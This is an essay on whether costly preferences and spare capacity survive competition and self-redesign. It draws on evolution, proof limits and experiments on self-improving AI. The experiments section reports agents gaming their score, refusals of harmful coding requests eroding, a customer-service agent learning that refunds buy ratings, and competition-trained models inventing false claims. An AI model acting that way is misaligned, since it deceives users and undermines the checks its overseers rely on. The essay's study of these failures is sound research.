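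A designer needs fewer trials if it reduces the noise. If giving both groups the same weather and customers cut the variation from 10% to 1%, 160,000 trials in each group would be enough. Simulations make this easy, but they always leave something out. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) stresses that an agent within the world has to rely on models that fit inside it, and also has to reason about itself. The agent's rivals, who are also changing, are probably the hardest thing to model.

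Selection is also slow to act on such small effects. A type with a 0.01% advantage that starts as one in a million needs about 138,000 generations to become as common as its rival. So a habit with a very small disadvantage could last a long time among agents that would drop it at once if they knew of the disadvantage.

### Why the part is there

Parts of a complex system often do several jobs, and a designer may know about only one of them. One variant of the human gene for apolipoprotein E raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease but lowers the risk of diarrhoea in childhood. A designer who studied only older people would want to remove it. Suppose a part of an agent is connected to ten others, and each connection has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hiding a fatal problem. Removing the part then carries about a 1% risk of a fatal problem, which is already too high for the agent with the wasteful habit.

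In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) suggest that anyone trying to improve on human biology should first ask why people have not already evolved the change if it would be an improvement. They think three kinds of answer justify going ahead.

Extra mental energy could have been dangerous when food was scarce, because the brain uses about 20% of the body's energy despite making up only 2% of its mass. Many people now have more food than they need, so a drug that made the brain use more energy might have no serious hidden drawback. This reasoning applies less well to sleep, because sleep does more than save energy.

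People may also want something that evolution did not favour. Humans never evolved an easy way to switch off fertility because it would have reduced their number of descendants, but that is no reason for a couple who want two children to avoid contraception.

A useful change may be missing because evolution was unable to produce it. Living cells can't make titanium bones. Evolution may be unable to remove the appendix gradually, because a smaller appendix is more likely to become infected, whereas a surgeon can remove it all at once. Some changes have not had time to spread.

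If the evolutionary reasons for a trait are clear and none of these answers fits, Bostrom and Sandberg expect the change to fail or backfire. If nobody knows the reasons, other evidence, such as a long record of safe use, may justify trying the change. Even then, they advise great caution and watching for subtle side effects. They intend the question to supplement clinical trials, which can miss slow or hidden harm.

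In "The Wisdom of Nature", Bostrom and Sandberg ask why, if a proposed human enhancement is a good idea, evolution hasn't already produced it. One possible answer is that we want something different from what evolution selected for. An agent that redesigns itself purely to compete can't often give that answer, because it wants roughly what selection rewards. It has to show that conditions have changed or that evolution couldn't make the change. For an em this would often be easy. It no longer needs an appetite for sugar, for example, since it doesn't eat. Friendship is harder, because it may support trust, memory and motivation in ways that nobody has fully traced. If engineers had built a mind from scratch and kept good notes, they could look up why a part was there. Notes would help much less with a mind that came out of training, where nobody chose the parts one by one.

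### What proof can and can't settle

A designer cannot always replace trials with proof. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no general method can correctly determine for every program whether it has a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have that property or none do.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) sets out the full proof, which relies on Alan Turing's discovery that no general method can tell whether any given program will finish running. Suppose somebody had a perfect test for whether a program will ever burn a book. They could take any calculation and write a program that does the calculation and then burns a book, so that it burns a book only if the calculation finishes. They could therefore use the test to tell whether any calculation finishes, which Turing had shown to be impossible.

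Rice's theorem assumes that the test must give a correct answer for every possible program and that the computer has unlimited memory. It doesn't stop anyone from proving that one particular program is safe. A cautious agent could also reject every change it failed to prove safe, including some harmless ones. Similarly, as *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026) explains, many programming languages restrict how people may write code so that a machine can check certain properties before the program runs.

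Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, conclude that developers should design AI systems to guarantee the right behaviour, because they can't count on checking an arbitrary system afterwards. Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, proposes requiring self-modifying systems to supply a proof with each modification. A competitor that followed this rule would be safer, but it would keep every inefficiency it could not prove safe to remove.

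An agent that relies on proof faces another difficulty when it wants to build a successor at least as clever as itself. It can't check all the successor's future decisions, because if it could work them out itself it would hardly need the successor. Instead, it has to show in general that whatever the successor proves is true. A theorem Martin Löb proved in 1955 blocks this. A consistent proof system that includes ordinary arithmetic can prove "if this statement is provable in the system, then it is true" only for statements it can already prove. An agent that uses such a system therefore can't give a general guarantee of its own reasoning, or of a successor that reasons by the same rules. It could approve a successor with weaker rules, but that successor could only approve one with weaker rules still. Researchers call this problem the Löbian obstacle.

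*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests getting round the obstacle by limiting which parts of its own code a machine may rewrite. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) offers systems of reasoning in which Löb's theorem does not apply. The obstacle only affects agents that insist on proof. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that it doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and they sketch conditions under which such an agent would have no reason to change how it makes decisions.

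Demski and colleagues' main condition is that results depend on what an agent does, not on how it thinks. This is enough if the agent chooses its whole plan at once. If it chooses one action at a time, it also has to avoid getting stuck in a bad pattern. Suppose it presses a button twice, forgetting the first choice before it makes the second, and gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it expects to press red the other time, it will press red now. Demski and colleagues rule out such patterns by assumption, and acknowledge that this comes close to assuming that the agent trusts itself. Their main condition would fail in the bargains that Miller and colleagues describe, where rivals inspect an agent's goals and reward it for changing them.

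The Löbian obstacle probably protects very little in practice. An agent that was 99.9% sure of its successor could go ahead, and the remaining 0.1% would be its p in the formula above.

### Errors that grow

How far could things go wrong if it went ahead many times? Jakub Tětek, Marek Sklenka and Tomáš Gavenčiak, whose *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* showed that errors of choice can grow exponentially, also worked out how fast. By step t, the loss can reach

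ε / γ^(t−1)

up to the point where the agent loses everything. Here ε is the largest loss that the agent's imperfect choices may cause, as the agent values it at the start. γ is the weight that it gives to each step compared with the one before. If γ is 0.9, a loss ten steps away counts for only 35% as much as the same loss now. A mistake that looks tiny today can therefore be enormous when it arrives.

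If ε is 1% of everything the agent could gain, the agent may lose all of it after 44 further steps when γ is 0.9, or after 459 steps when γ is 0.99. Competition could make the problem worse, since an agent has less reason to care about the distant future if it expects a rival to destroy it soon.

This is a worst case. It assumes that the agent can rewrite itself completely at every step, that nobody outside corrects it, that redesign has no direct effect on the world, and that the agent's goals neither reward nor penalize redesign itself. Most agents might do far better, and an agent that let an earlier version of itself veto changes would not meet these assumptions.

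### Losing the ability to learn

A change that improves an agent's current results can make the agent worse at learning later. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, call this the utility–learning tension.

An agent might separate good investments from bad ones by fitting a curve to past results. A curve with more bends can fit more results. With enough bends, it can fit 20 results perfectly even if they were pure luck, so the perfect fit doesn't help the agent predict the twenty-first. The capacity of a set of rules, such as these curves, is the largest number of cases that the rules can fit no matter how those cases turn out.

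Wang, Dorchen and Jin prove that an agent keeps a guarantee of learning reliably from enough data, whatever the world is like, if and only if all the rules it could ever reach by modifying itself have, taken together, a limited capacity. They also describe an agent that can destroy this guarantee even though it makes each change only after proving that the change raises its utility. This agent gets a bonus for capacity itself and can always find a change that adds capacity without fitting the existing data any worse, so it keeps adding capacity without limit.

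The theorem assumes that the data are independent samples from a source that never changes, that no single error can be infinitely bad, and that the agent changes one kind of thing at a time. Rivals would make the source change. The theorem concerns a guarantee that holds in every possible world, but Wang and colleagues point out that large AI models often learn well without one, so an agent that lost it might still do fine.

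One proposed safeguard is for an agent to accept a change only if it stays within a fixed limit on capacity and improves results on separate data by more than a set margin. Suppose the agent makes errors 30% of the time, the best rule within the limit would make errors 10% of the time, and every accepted change must lower the true error rate by at least one percentage point. Then the agent can accept at most 20 changes, and any inefficiency worth less than one point stays permanently.

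The margin must also allow for chance. If the formula's unspecified constant is 1, a capacity of 100 and 10,000 separate cases give an uncertainty of roughly 10 percentage points, and the safeguard would reject any measured improvement smaller than about 20 points. With a million cases, it would reject only improvements smaller than about two points.

An agent in a hurry would have a reason to weaken this safeguard, so the safeguard itself needs protection. Wang and colleagues don't claim to have solved that problem. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) warns that self-modification could leave an agent unable to learn properly from later correction. An agent in that state might not recover its love of music even if its friends tried to help.

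### Getting better at the wrong thing

An agent can't observe its own fitness directly, so it has to rely on proxies such as last year's profits, orders filled, or tests passed. Proxy failure occurs when an agent keeps improving a proxy after doing so has stopped improving what the agent cares about. Wang and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that edits a program until it passes all the tests the agent can see, whether or not it would pass others. A survey of AI self-improvement, *From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* (2026), lists self-confirming loops among the field's typical failures.

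The courier firm whose riders play chess at noon could fail like this. Say that the game uses up deliveries in proportion to the time it takes, but that the riders' news about closed roads saves some. The first few minutes of talk are the most useful:

| Share of the day spent on chess | Deliveries lost | Deliveries saved | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 16 | 24 | 8 |
| 9% | 9 | 18 | 9 |
| 4% | 4 | 12 | 8 |
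| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The manager can measure how long the game takes, but she blames a blocked road on bad luck. Cutting the game from 16% to 9% helps the firm, which makes her more confident in her measurements. If she goes on to abolish the game, the firm ends up worse off than it was before she cut the game at all.

This often happens because costs are easier to measure than benefits. An hour of chess is plainly an hour without deliveries, but it may take thousands of trials to find out how that hour benefits the firm. Proxy failure therefore does little to protect non-fitness values. A manager who knew about the danger might stop cutting early and leave the riders some chess that earned nothing, but one who didn't would cut the useful play along with the useless. Rivals that stopped at 9% would then gain on her firm, but only because their chess was good for business.

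### Backups, copies and lucky survivors

Software agents can reduce many of these problems. An agent that keeps a backup need not lose everything when an edit fails. If it could restore itself after losing one year's income, the bad bet in the first example would risk 100 instead of 2,000, and the agent could accept up to a 15% chance of failure instead of 0.75%.

Copies help even more. Suppose that 1,000 identical agents have the same wasteful habit, and an extra copy tries the edit first. The design work still costs 5 in total. If the trial succeeds, the 1,000 agents save 20,000 in total. If it fails, they lose a copy worth 2,000. The trial is worth running even with a 90% chance of failure, because the expected gain is 2,000 and the expected loss, including the design work, is 1,805.

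But a trial only catches faults that show up while it lasts. If a fault takes ten years to appear and the agents adopt the edit after one, it may ruin all of them together. Waiting ten years would protect them but lose half the savings. Restoring a backup can't bring back customers who left during the breakdown. If an edit has changed what an agent wants, the agent may not want to restore its old self, so somebody else would have to hold the backup and have the power to use it, as in Bostrom's safety pact.

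Caution also has trouble surviving selection. Suppose that 1,000 careful agents refuse an edit and 1,000 reckless ones accept it. The edit destroys half of the reckless agents but gives the rest a lasting 1% growth advantage per generation. The survivors become as numerous as the careful agents after 70 generations. If the edit destroyed 99% of the reckless agents, the ten survivors would still catch up in about 463 generations. Accepting the edit would be a terrible bet for each agent, but the survivors' descendants would still take over. Careless laboratories spread in a similar way in Smaldino and McElreath's model, because others copied the lucky ones. Careful agents could wait to see who survived and then adopt the proven edit at little risk, but they would also lose the habit it removes.

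Some kinds of recklessness lose out even when some of the gambles succeed. Suppose each improvement gave a 1% advantage that lasted only one generation because rivals soon matched it, and each gamble carried a 2% chance of ruin. The reckless type would then shrink by about 1% per generation relative to the careful one.

### How low the floor can go

Some slack survives redesign because an agent has no reason to remove a waste smaller than c + pL, where c is the share of its resources that the edit uses, p is the chance that the edit goes wrong, and L is the share the agent would then lose. Suppose a single agent has no backup, and an edit would use 0.25% of its resources and have a 0.5% chance of destroying it. L is then 100%, so the threshold is 0.75%. Singing for an hour a week takes about 0.6% of the agent's time, so the agent has no reason to remove it.

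It would not be safe in a group of 1,000 copies that shared the design work and tried the edit on one of them first. Each copy's share of the work would be tiny, as would its risk from any fault that the trial revealed. If the trial missed one fatal fault in ten, the remaining risk would be 0.05%, which would be nearly the whole floor. Longer trials, more realistic simulations, better records of what each part does and designs that are easier to check would lower that risk further. Rivals that changed quickly would raise it, since trial results would soon be out of date.

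Anything that uses up resources is better protected when the loss is hard to detect. To detect a waste of 0.05% when outcomes vary by 10%, the group would need 640,000 trials with the habit and as many without it. But most of what people fear losing uses resources in ways that are easy to detect. An em's free evening takes four hours out of 24, or 17% of the computing she uses, and an employer can measure that with a clock.

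Even very small pleasures may be less secure than the floor suggests. An hour of music a year takes about 0.01% of an agent's time, too little to justify a separate edit. But 100 pleasures of that size take 1%, and if they all depend on a general capacity for enjoyment, a designer could remove that capacity in one edit and run the risk only once.

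## What self-modifying AI systems have done in experiments

Some of today's AI systems rewrite parts of themselves, and researchers have measured what these systems gained and lost. Researchers can't observe a system removing its own enjoyment, because nobody knows whether today's systems enjoy anything.

Most self-modifying AI systems consist of a language model inside a larger program. The model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The program gives the model a prompt containing its instructions, notes on earlier tasks, and tools such as a file editor, and it sets the order of steps, or workflow. The system can change its prompt, notes, tools and workflow by editing text or code. Changing the weights takes further training, although a model can write its own training examples. In all the experiments below, people set up the process and decided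 how to measure success, although some models made up their own practice problems.

### An agent that edits its own code

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber imagined an agent, which he called a Gödel machine, that would change itself only after proving that the change would help. Such an agent would rarely change anything. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test.

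The system starts with a single coding agent that has one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent studies records of its own test results, proposes an improvement and writes it into a new version of its code. The new agent then tries 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it tries 50 more, and the strongest agents try another 140. Every agent that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

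After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a test built from real software problems, compared with 20.0% for the original agent. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. Chance typically moves a score of 50% on 200 tasks by only about 3.5 points, so it can't account for much of the gain on SWE-bench. The improvements also helped with a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on which the original agent solved 19.0% of the tasks and the improved one 59.5%.

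The changes were mundane, and none altered the language model's weights. The original agent could only view or replace a whole file, while a later version could view particular lines and replace a single passage. Other versions tried a task several times and picked the best attempt.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the system without the archive, so that each agent could only modify the latest working version. It did worse, because one bad change handicapped everything that came after it. In the full system, two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents. The archive kept them available for further changes, much as weak competition lets animals with an unfinished eye survive. When the original agent made all the changes, progress soon slowed, which suggests that the improved agents had also become better at improving agents.

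In a side experiment, one agent gamed its measure, raising its score without fixing the fault that the researchers wanted fixed.

These agents could not change everything about how they improved. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes a successor that can also change the part of itself that writes the changes. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that such systems have made gains in several fields, not just programming. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how well an agent's whole line of descendants performs, a measure closer to biological fitness than a score on one test.

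### Restraints that wear away

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for malicious software. Refusing doesn't raise an agent's score on ordinary programming tasks, so it is a rough stand-in for a value that gives no competitive advantage. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested whether such restraints survive self-improvement.

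In one experiment by Shao and colleagues, an agent built on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds on ordinary software problems and wrote notes on which strategies worked. In another, a program spent 20 rounds improving the workflow that a smaller model, Qwen2.5-72B, used for coding exercises. The researchers gave both systems harmful programming requests before and after these changes. They then tried a simple fix for each, telling the first to treat its notes as references rather than rules and the second to pay attention to safety when it combined answers.

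| What changed | Response to harmful requests | Before | After | After the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Notes | Carried out | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Carried out | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The new workflow, which looked harmless, had the model answer each request three times and then chose among the answers. This gave the model three chances to comply. If each attempt had a separate 36.3% chance of being a refusal, all three would be refusals only 4.8% of the time, close to the 5.6% refusal rate that Shao and colleagues measured. The match may be partly luck, because attempts at the same request are not really independent. The selection step also tended to pick detailed answers, and working malicious software is more detailed than a refusal.

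Models that trained themselves by changing their weights also became less safe. One type, which learned by setting itself coding problems and solving them, became less safe over 200 training steps even though its training material contained nothing openly harmful. Safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training.

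The decline can be sudden. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent's behaviour was stable for 50 rounds, then got much worse after it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings.

The paper also found that agents built on leading models were careless with tools, making or using them unsafely in about 65% of test cases. There was no earlier, safer version of these agents to compare them with, so the result doesn't show that self-improvement made them less safe.

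*SEABench* (2026) raises a related objection to the whole study, that comparing agents before and after self-improvement doesn't establish that it caused particular failures. The fall in refusals from 99.4% to 54.4% is too large to attribute to chance, but the study compared an agent without notes to one with notes, so the useful strategies in the notes may not have caused it. A long block of unrelated text about programming might have distracted the model just as much.

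Restraints can also weaken when nothing rewards performance. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026), researchers repeatedly trained models on the models' own safe answers, but the models still became increasingly misaligned over successive rounds. So far the researchers have found this in two model families, with up to 32 billion weights. It resembles the earlier example of careless redesign, in which some art lovers accidentally stopped caring about art at every step.

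This makes it harder to blame competition for the other losses. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that safety lowers performance and that evolution removes whatever lowers performance, unless the score takes safety into account. It calculates that losing 1% of safety per generation would total a loss of about 40% after 50 generations. The arithmetic is right, but nobody has measured a steady loss over so many generations. The survey does cite evidence that safety training makes models somewhat worse at reasoning, so selection could favor less safe models. But the ordinary software problems in Shao and colleagues' study gave the agents little or nothing to refuse, so refusing can hardly have lowered their scores. The agents' restraint may have weakened because nothing in the process maintained it.

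### Competing for customers, votes and attention

El and Zou (2025) tested competition more directly in *Moloch's Bargain*, which takes its title from Alexander's essay. They trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience with sales pitches for products, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories.

El and Zou had a model write two messages for each product, candidate or story. Another language model played twenty people with different biographies, who each commented on the messages and chose one. El and Zou then trained the first model on the winning message. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict the comments. They compared the trained and untrained models on 1,024 new cases for each task, using a separate language model to look for false or harmful content.

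These results are for the second version. If training had made no difference, the trained model would have won 50% of its contests against the untrained one.

| Task and model | Contests won after training | False or misleading messages before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
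| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the news story said at least 78. The models did this despite instructions to stay truthful. Campaign statements also became more populist, which El and Zou define as using rhetoric that sets the people against a corrupt enemy. The share of such statements from Qwen rose from 26.7% to 29.9%.

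Some of these increases are tiny. For Qwen's sales pitches, the rise from 0.9% to 1.3% amounts to about four messages in 1,024. The increase in Qwen's false social media posts is much larger, from about 17 to 49. The 6.3% gain in sales and the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing that appear together in the paper's summary come from different versions of the training. The version that gained 6.3 points in sales raised deception by 5.7%.

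Winning did not always require dishonesty. Llama's social media posts won more readers and became more accurate, while Qwen's sales pitches became slightly less honest and won almost no extra customers. A model may pick up a livelier style that the audience likes and invent details as a side effect.

The audiences were simulated, which limits what the results show about real ones. El and Zou repeated the study with simulated people who had an age, an education and an income but no life story. Populism again increased, by an average of 19% of its original rate, and misleading sales pitches by 18%. False election claims didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

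El and Zou also showed real people pairs of product descriptions, one written by the trained Llama model and one by the untrained version. People preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), which is close to the simulated result. But the participants never received the product, and a customer whose silicone case turned out to be plastic could return it and leave a bad review. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might punish invented claims in ways their simulation left out.

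### How far self-improvement has gone by late 2026

Outside such experiments, AI companies use their models to help build the next ones. Claude now writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the company released its coding agent, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. Each engineer now adds about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, from a starting share of at most 1%.

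These are the companies' own figures, and an engineer who adds eight times as much code isn't necessarily making eight times as much progress. People at Anthropic still have to review the code, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the review has become the bottleneck. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also says that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up its own development.

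AI agents seem to do best where improvements are easy to find. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) note that several observers think agents have so far found only the easy improvements. In one public contest, people had made the training of a small language model 33 times faster through 82 improvements. The Decoder reports that when the research organization METR gave six AI models an already highly optimized version of the training process, they made only small further improvements.

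Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate whether this feedback is strong enough to sustain itself. They ask whether progress would keep accelerating if companies stopped adding staff and computing power. In their model it would if

return on research × response of research to AI × response of AI to better methods > 1

The first quantity, how much faster methods improve as research effort grows, is set at 1 because both have roughly tripled each year. The third, how much more capable AI becomes as methods improve, is estimated at about 6.5. The second therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks, would have to make research about 15% more productive.

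Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude models gained 16 points between early 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8, so this estimate implies a productivity gain of about 9% per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4). At the threshold of 15% per point, staff would have become about nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate, so the feedback was probably well below the threshold over this period.

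They also think the effect of each point is growing, and an average over the past 16 points could hide a much larger effect from the latest ones. In a note for METR (2026), two of them call their calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration. Shortages of computing power, data or good research judgement might still prevent one.

### Who chose to compete

El and Zou set up the contests in their study and decided to train the models on the winning messages. The models didn't decide to give up honesty for votes. The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine did propose their own changes, but only to score better on programming tests that people had set. None of these experiments therefore tests whether an agent that understood what it was losing would refuse the change, as the argument for goal preservation predicts.

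It is also unclear whether the systems lost anything they valued. The agent with the notes kept the same weights throughout, so it presumably still had whatever inclination to refuse it had learned in training. One added instruction brought back more than a quarter of the lost refusals. This is a little like the overworked law associates, who still wanted their evenings and would have taken them if the firm had changed its rules. Retraining may change the inclination itself, because it changes the model. But a model can be trained to refuse without caring about the people its refusals protect, and nobody has shown that any of these systems cared.

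The results are better evidence about developers, who do compete and decide what the score includes. The Darwin Gödel Machine discarded every agent that lost the ability to edit code. Its designers could also have made it discard agents that failed to refuse harmful requests, and Zhang and colleagues suggest adding safety to what such systems are tested on. A developer who did this would have to pay for the extra tests and might improve its agents more slowly than a rival.

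Some developers accept disadvantages of this kind. When El and Zou tried to train an OpenAI model on election messages, the company's system rejected the job, although OpenAI had no comparable ban on training for sales or social media. Anthropic has called for a worldwide way to slow or pause the most advanced AI development, with each company able to check that the others had complied.

A closer test of self-optimization would give an agent a well-documented preference that lowered its score, show the agent the size of the loss, and let it remove the preference. Researchers would also need to run the agent alongside rivals without the preference, since an agent that kept its preference might still leave fewer copies than they did.

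## When slack is itself a competitive advantage

An agent that uses resources to satisfy a preference may leave fewer copies of itself than its rivals do, but some things that look wasteful help an agent win. A farmer who holds back a tenth of her grain sows less than a neighbour who plants everything, but she is better off when a harvest fails. Spare capacity can also replace parts that break, or give an agent time to look for a better way of working. Strictly speaking, capacity that improves an agent's chances in these ways is not slack, but it looks like slack in an ordinary year. If even ruthless competitors had to keep it, leisure and music might survive by using some of it.

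### Why the best average can lose

Suppose that good and bad years are equally likely. A specialist doubles its numbers in a good year but keeps only 30% of them in a bad one. A hedger grows less in good years and loses less in bad ones:

| | Good year | Bad year | Average | Size after ten years of each kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | × 2.0 | × 0.3 | 1.15 | 0.6% of the original |
| Hedger | × 1.3 | × 0.9 | 1.10 | 4.8 times the original |

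The specialist has the better average, yet it almost disappears. Autzen and Okasha (2022), in *On geometric mean fitness*, set out the reason in a few steps. If a population starts at size N0 and multiplies by W1 in the first year, W2 in the second and so on, its size after t years is

N = N0 × W1 × W2 × … × Wt

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln N = ln N0 + ln W1 + ln W2 + … + ln Wt

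The logarithm of the population therefore grows each year by the average of the ln W terms. Over many independent years, that average settles at its expected value, E(ln W), so in the long run the population grows as if it multiplied every year by

G = e^E(ln W)

The long-run growth factor per year is the geometric mean of the yearly multipliers. With two equally likely kinds of year, this is the square root of the product of the two multipliers, which is √(2.0 × 0.3) = 0.77 for the specialist and √(1.3 × 0.9) = 1.08 for the hedger. Accepting a lower average in return for a smaller risk of ruinous years is called bet-hedging.

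The specialist's higher average comes from a few very lucky runs. Its expected size after 20 years is 16 times the original, compared with 6.7 times for the hedger. But it needs at least 15 good years out of 20 to finish ahead of the hedger, and the chance of that is about 2%.

We can also estimate what a reserve is worth. If the yearly multiplier stays fairly close to 1, long-run growth is lower than average growth by about half the variance. An agent whose results typically vary by 20% therefore loses about 2 percentage points of growth (0.2² / 2). A reserve that halved this variation to 10% would win back about 1.5 of those points, so an agent that wanted only to grow would keep the reserve if it lowered average growth by less than that.

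However, the long-run advantage of a higher geometric mean can come too late to matter. Autzen and Okasha warn that a type with this advantage may spend a long time close to extinction before it takes over. In *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability*, Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito (2025) simulated populations of 100 that could divide their offspring between two habitats. In the risky habitat, numbers rose by 20% with a probability of two-thirds and otherwise fell by 30%. In the safe one, they always fell by 2%. Putting about 85% of offspring in the risky habitat gave the highest geometric mean, but the best division for survival depended on how many generations the researchers counted.

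In another set of simulations, all the populations shrank at the same long-run rate, but those with larger swings were more likely to last 100 generations, presumably because a few good years could sustain them. A competitor that is already losing may therefore have reason to gamble with its reserves.

### Bacteria that hedge

In 2009 Hubertus Beaumont and colleagues reported watching bacteria evolve a form of bet-hedging. *The evolutionary emergence of stochastic phenotype switching in bacteria* (Rainey, Beaumont and colleagues, 2011) describes the experiment. The researchers kept 12 separate lines of *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and moved each one back and forth between still and shaken broth. After three days in a broth, they spread some of the bacteria on a plate and let colonies grow. They threw out every colony of the type that had started the round and started the next round from a single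 colony of a new type, so a line could continue only if it had produced one.

For eight rounds, the lines did this through new mutations. In the ninth, two of the 12 lines produced bacteria that switched at random between two forms, one with a thick outer capsule and one mostly without. Each form kept producing the other, so when the researchers threw out one, some of the other remained. One switching type had accumulated nine mutations, and the last alone was enough to cause the switching.

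Switching always produces some offspring with the wrong form for their surroundings. Rainey and colleagues think it still succeeded because the researchers eliminated the common type and restarted each line from one colony, though they say they haven't proved this. In later simulations, switching types that started out rare and grew more slowly than their rivals could still replace them.

The experiment is good evidence that hedging can evolve, but producing it took an unusually harsh rule, and ten of the lines had not evolved it by then. *Courting disaster*, a paper on how organisms diversify under risk, warns that biologists often assume random switching is bet-hedging without evidence that it raises geometric mean fitness in nature.

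Some bacteria hedge by being idle. In a growing population, a few cells stop growing, and they can survive an antibiotic that kills the others. The best rate of switching into this state depends on how often the bacteria encounter the antibiotic. This idleness has a competitive benefit, but the cells are dormant, and people want more than dormancy from time off.

### Spare parts and firebreaks

Redundancy means having more parts than a system needs on an ordinary day. Suppose a pump fails in one year out of 100. If a factory has two pumps that fail independently, both will fail in the same year about once in 10,000 years. But if a flood that ruins both pumps comes once in 1,000 years, the risk of losing both is about 11 times as high. The factory would gain more from moving the second pump upstairs than from buying a third. Similarly, a second copy of a program is a poor spare if it has the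 same fault as the first.

Designers who know which shocks to expect can keep less spare capacity, but their systems may then cope badly with other shocks. Carlson and Doyle illustrate this in *Highly Optimized Tolerance* with a model forest on a 32-by-32 grid. A spark lands on one square, and if it holds a tree, the fire burns every tree connected to it. The yield is the share of the grid that still has trees afterwards. With random planting, the yield begins to fall once trees fill about 60% of the squares, because most trees are then connected. If the forester instead puts each new tree where it adds most to the expected yield, the gaps between trees act as firebreaks, and the yield can exceed 90%.

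The forester's plan puts most of the firebreaks where sparks usually land, so a rare spark elsewhere burns a large area. A single tree in the wrong gap can also let a fire through. Carlson and Doyle argue that power grids, computer networks and living things likewise withstand the shocks that shaped them but are very sensitive to mistakes and surprises.

*Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* (Newman, Girvan and Farmer, 2002) solves a version of the model in which patches of forest should be smaller where sparks are denser, with the best size proportional to spark density raised to the power −2/3. Suppose 90% of sparks land in the northern half of a forest and 10% in the southern half. Southern patches should then be about 4.3 times as large as northern ones. If a northern patch has an area of 1, the average fire burns an area of 1.3, but this rises to 4.0 if the pattern of sparks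 reverses. With equal patches and the same total length of firebreak, the average fire would burn 1.8 either way. Equal patches reduce the average area burned only if the chance of a reversal is above about 18%, so competitors may have good reason to accept some fragility.

Newman and colleagues considered foresters who cared more about large losses than about small ones. On a 128-by-128 grid, a forester who wanted only the highest average yield got 90.4%. More cautious foresters got 90.0% or 88.8%, but fires no longer destroyed the whole forest. A forester who had to replant every year from the surviving trees would have a purely competitive reason for some of this caution, because a single total loss reduces the geometric mean of the yearly yields to zero.

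But competition can remove a reserve before anyone needs it. *Studies On Slack* describes a hypothetical species in which some animals have a shield against solar flares that raises their food needs by 1%. A flare comes once in an eon and kills every animal without a shield. Between flares the unshielded animals breed faster, so natural selection removes almost all the shields before the next flare. A designer who foresaw the flare would keep the shield or add it in time.

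The designer would still have to consider how deadly the flares were. If a flare killed only 90% of the unshielded animals, and a shield slowed growth by 1% per generation, the shield would be worth having only if flares came more often than about once every 231 generations.

Carmakers faced this kind of choice about computer chips. Toyota is famous for just-in-time manufacturing, in which parts arrive shortly before the factory needs them. But the earthquake and nuclear disaster of March 2011 cut off many of its suppliers. Shirouzu reports in *How Toyota thrives when the chips are down* that the company then required suppliers to hold two to six months' worth of chips for it, depending on how long new orders took to arrive.

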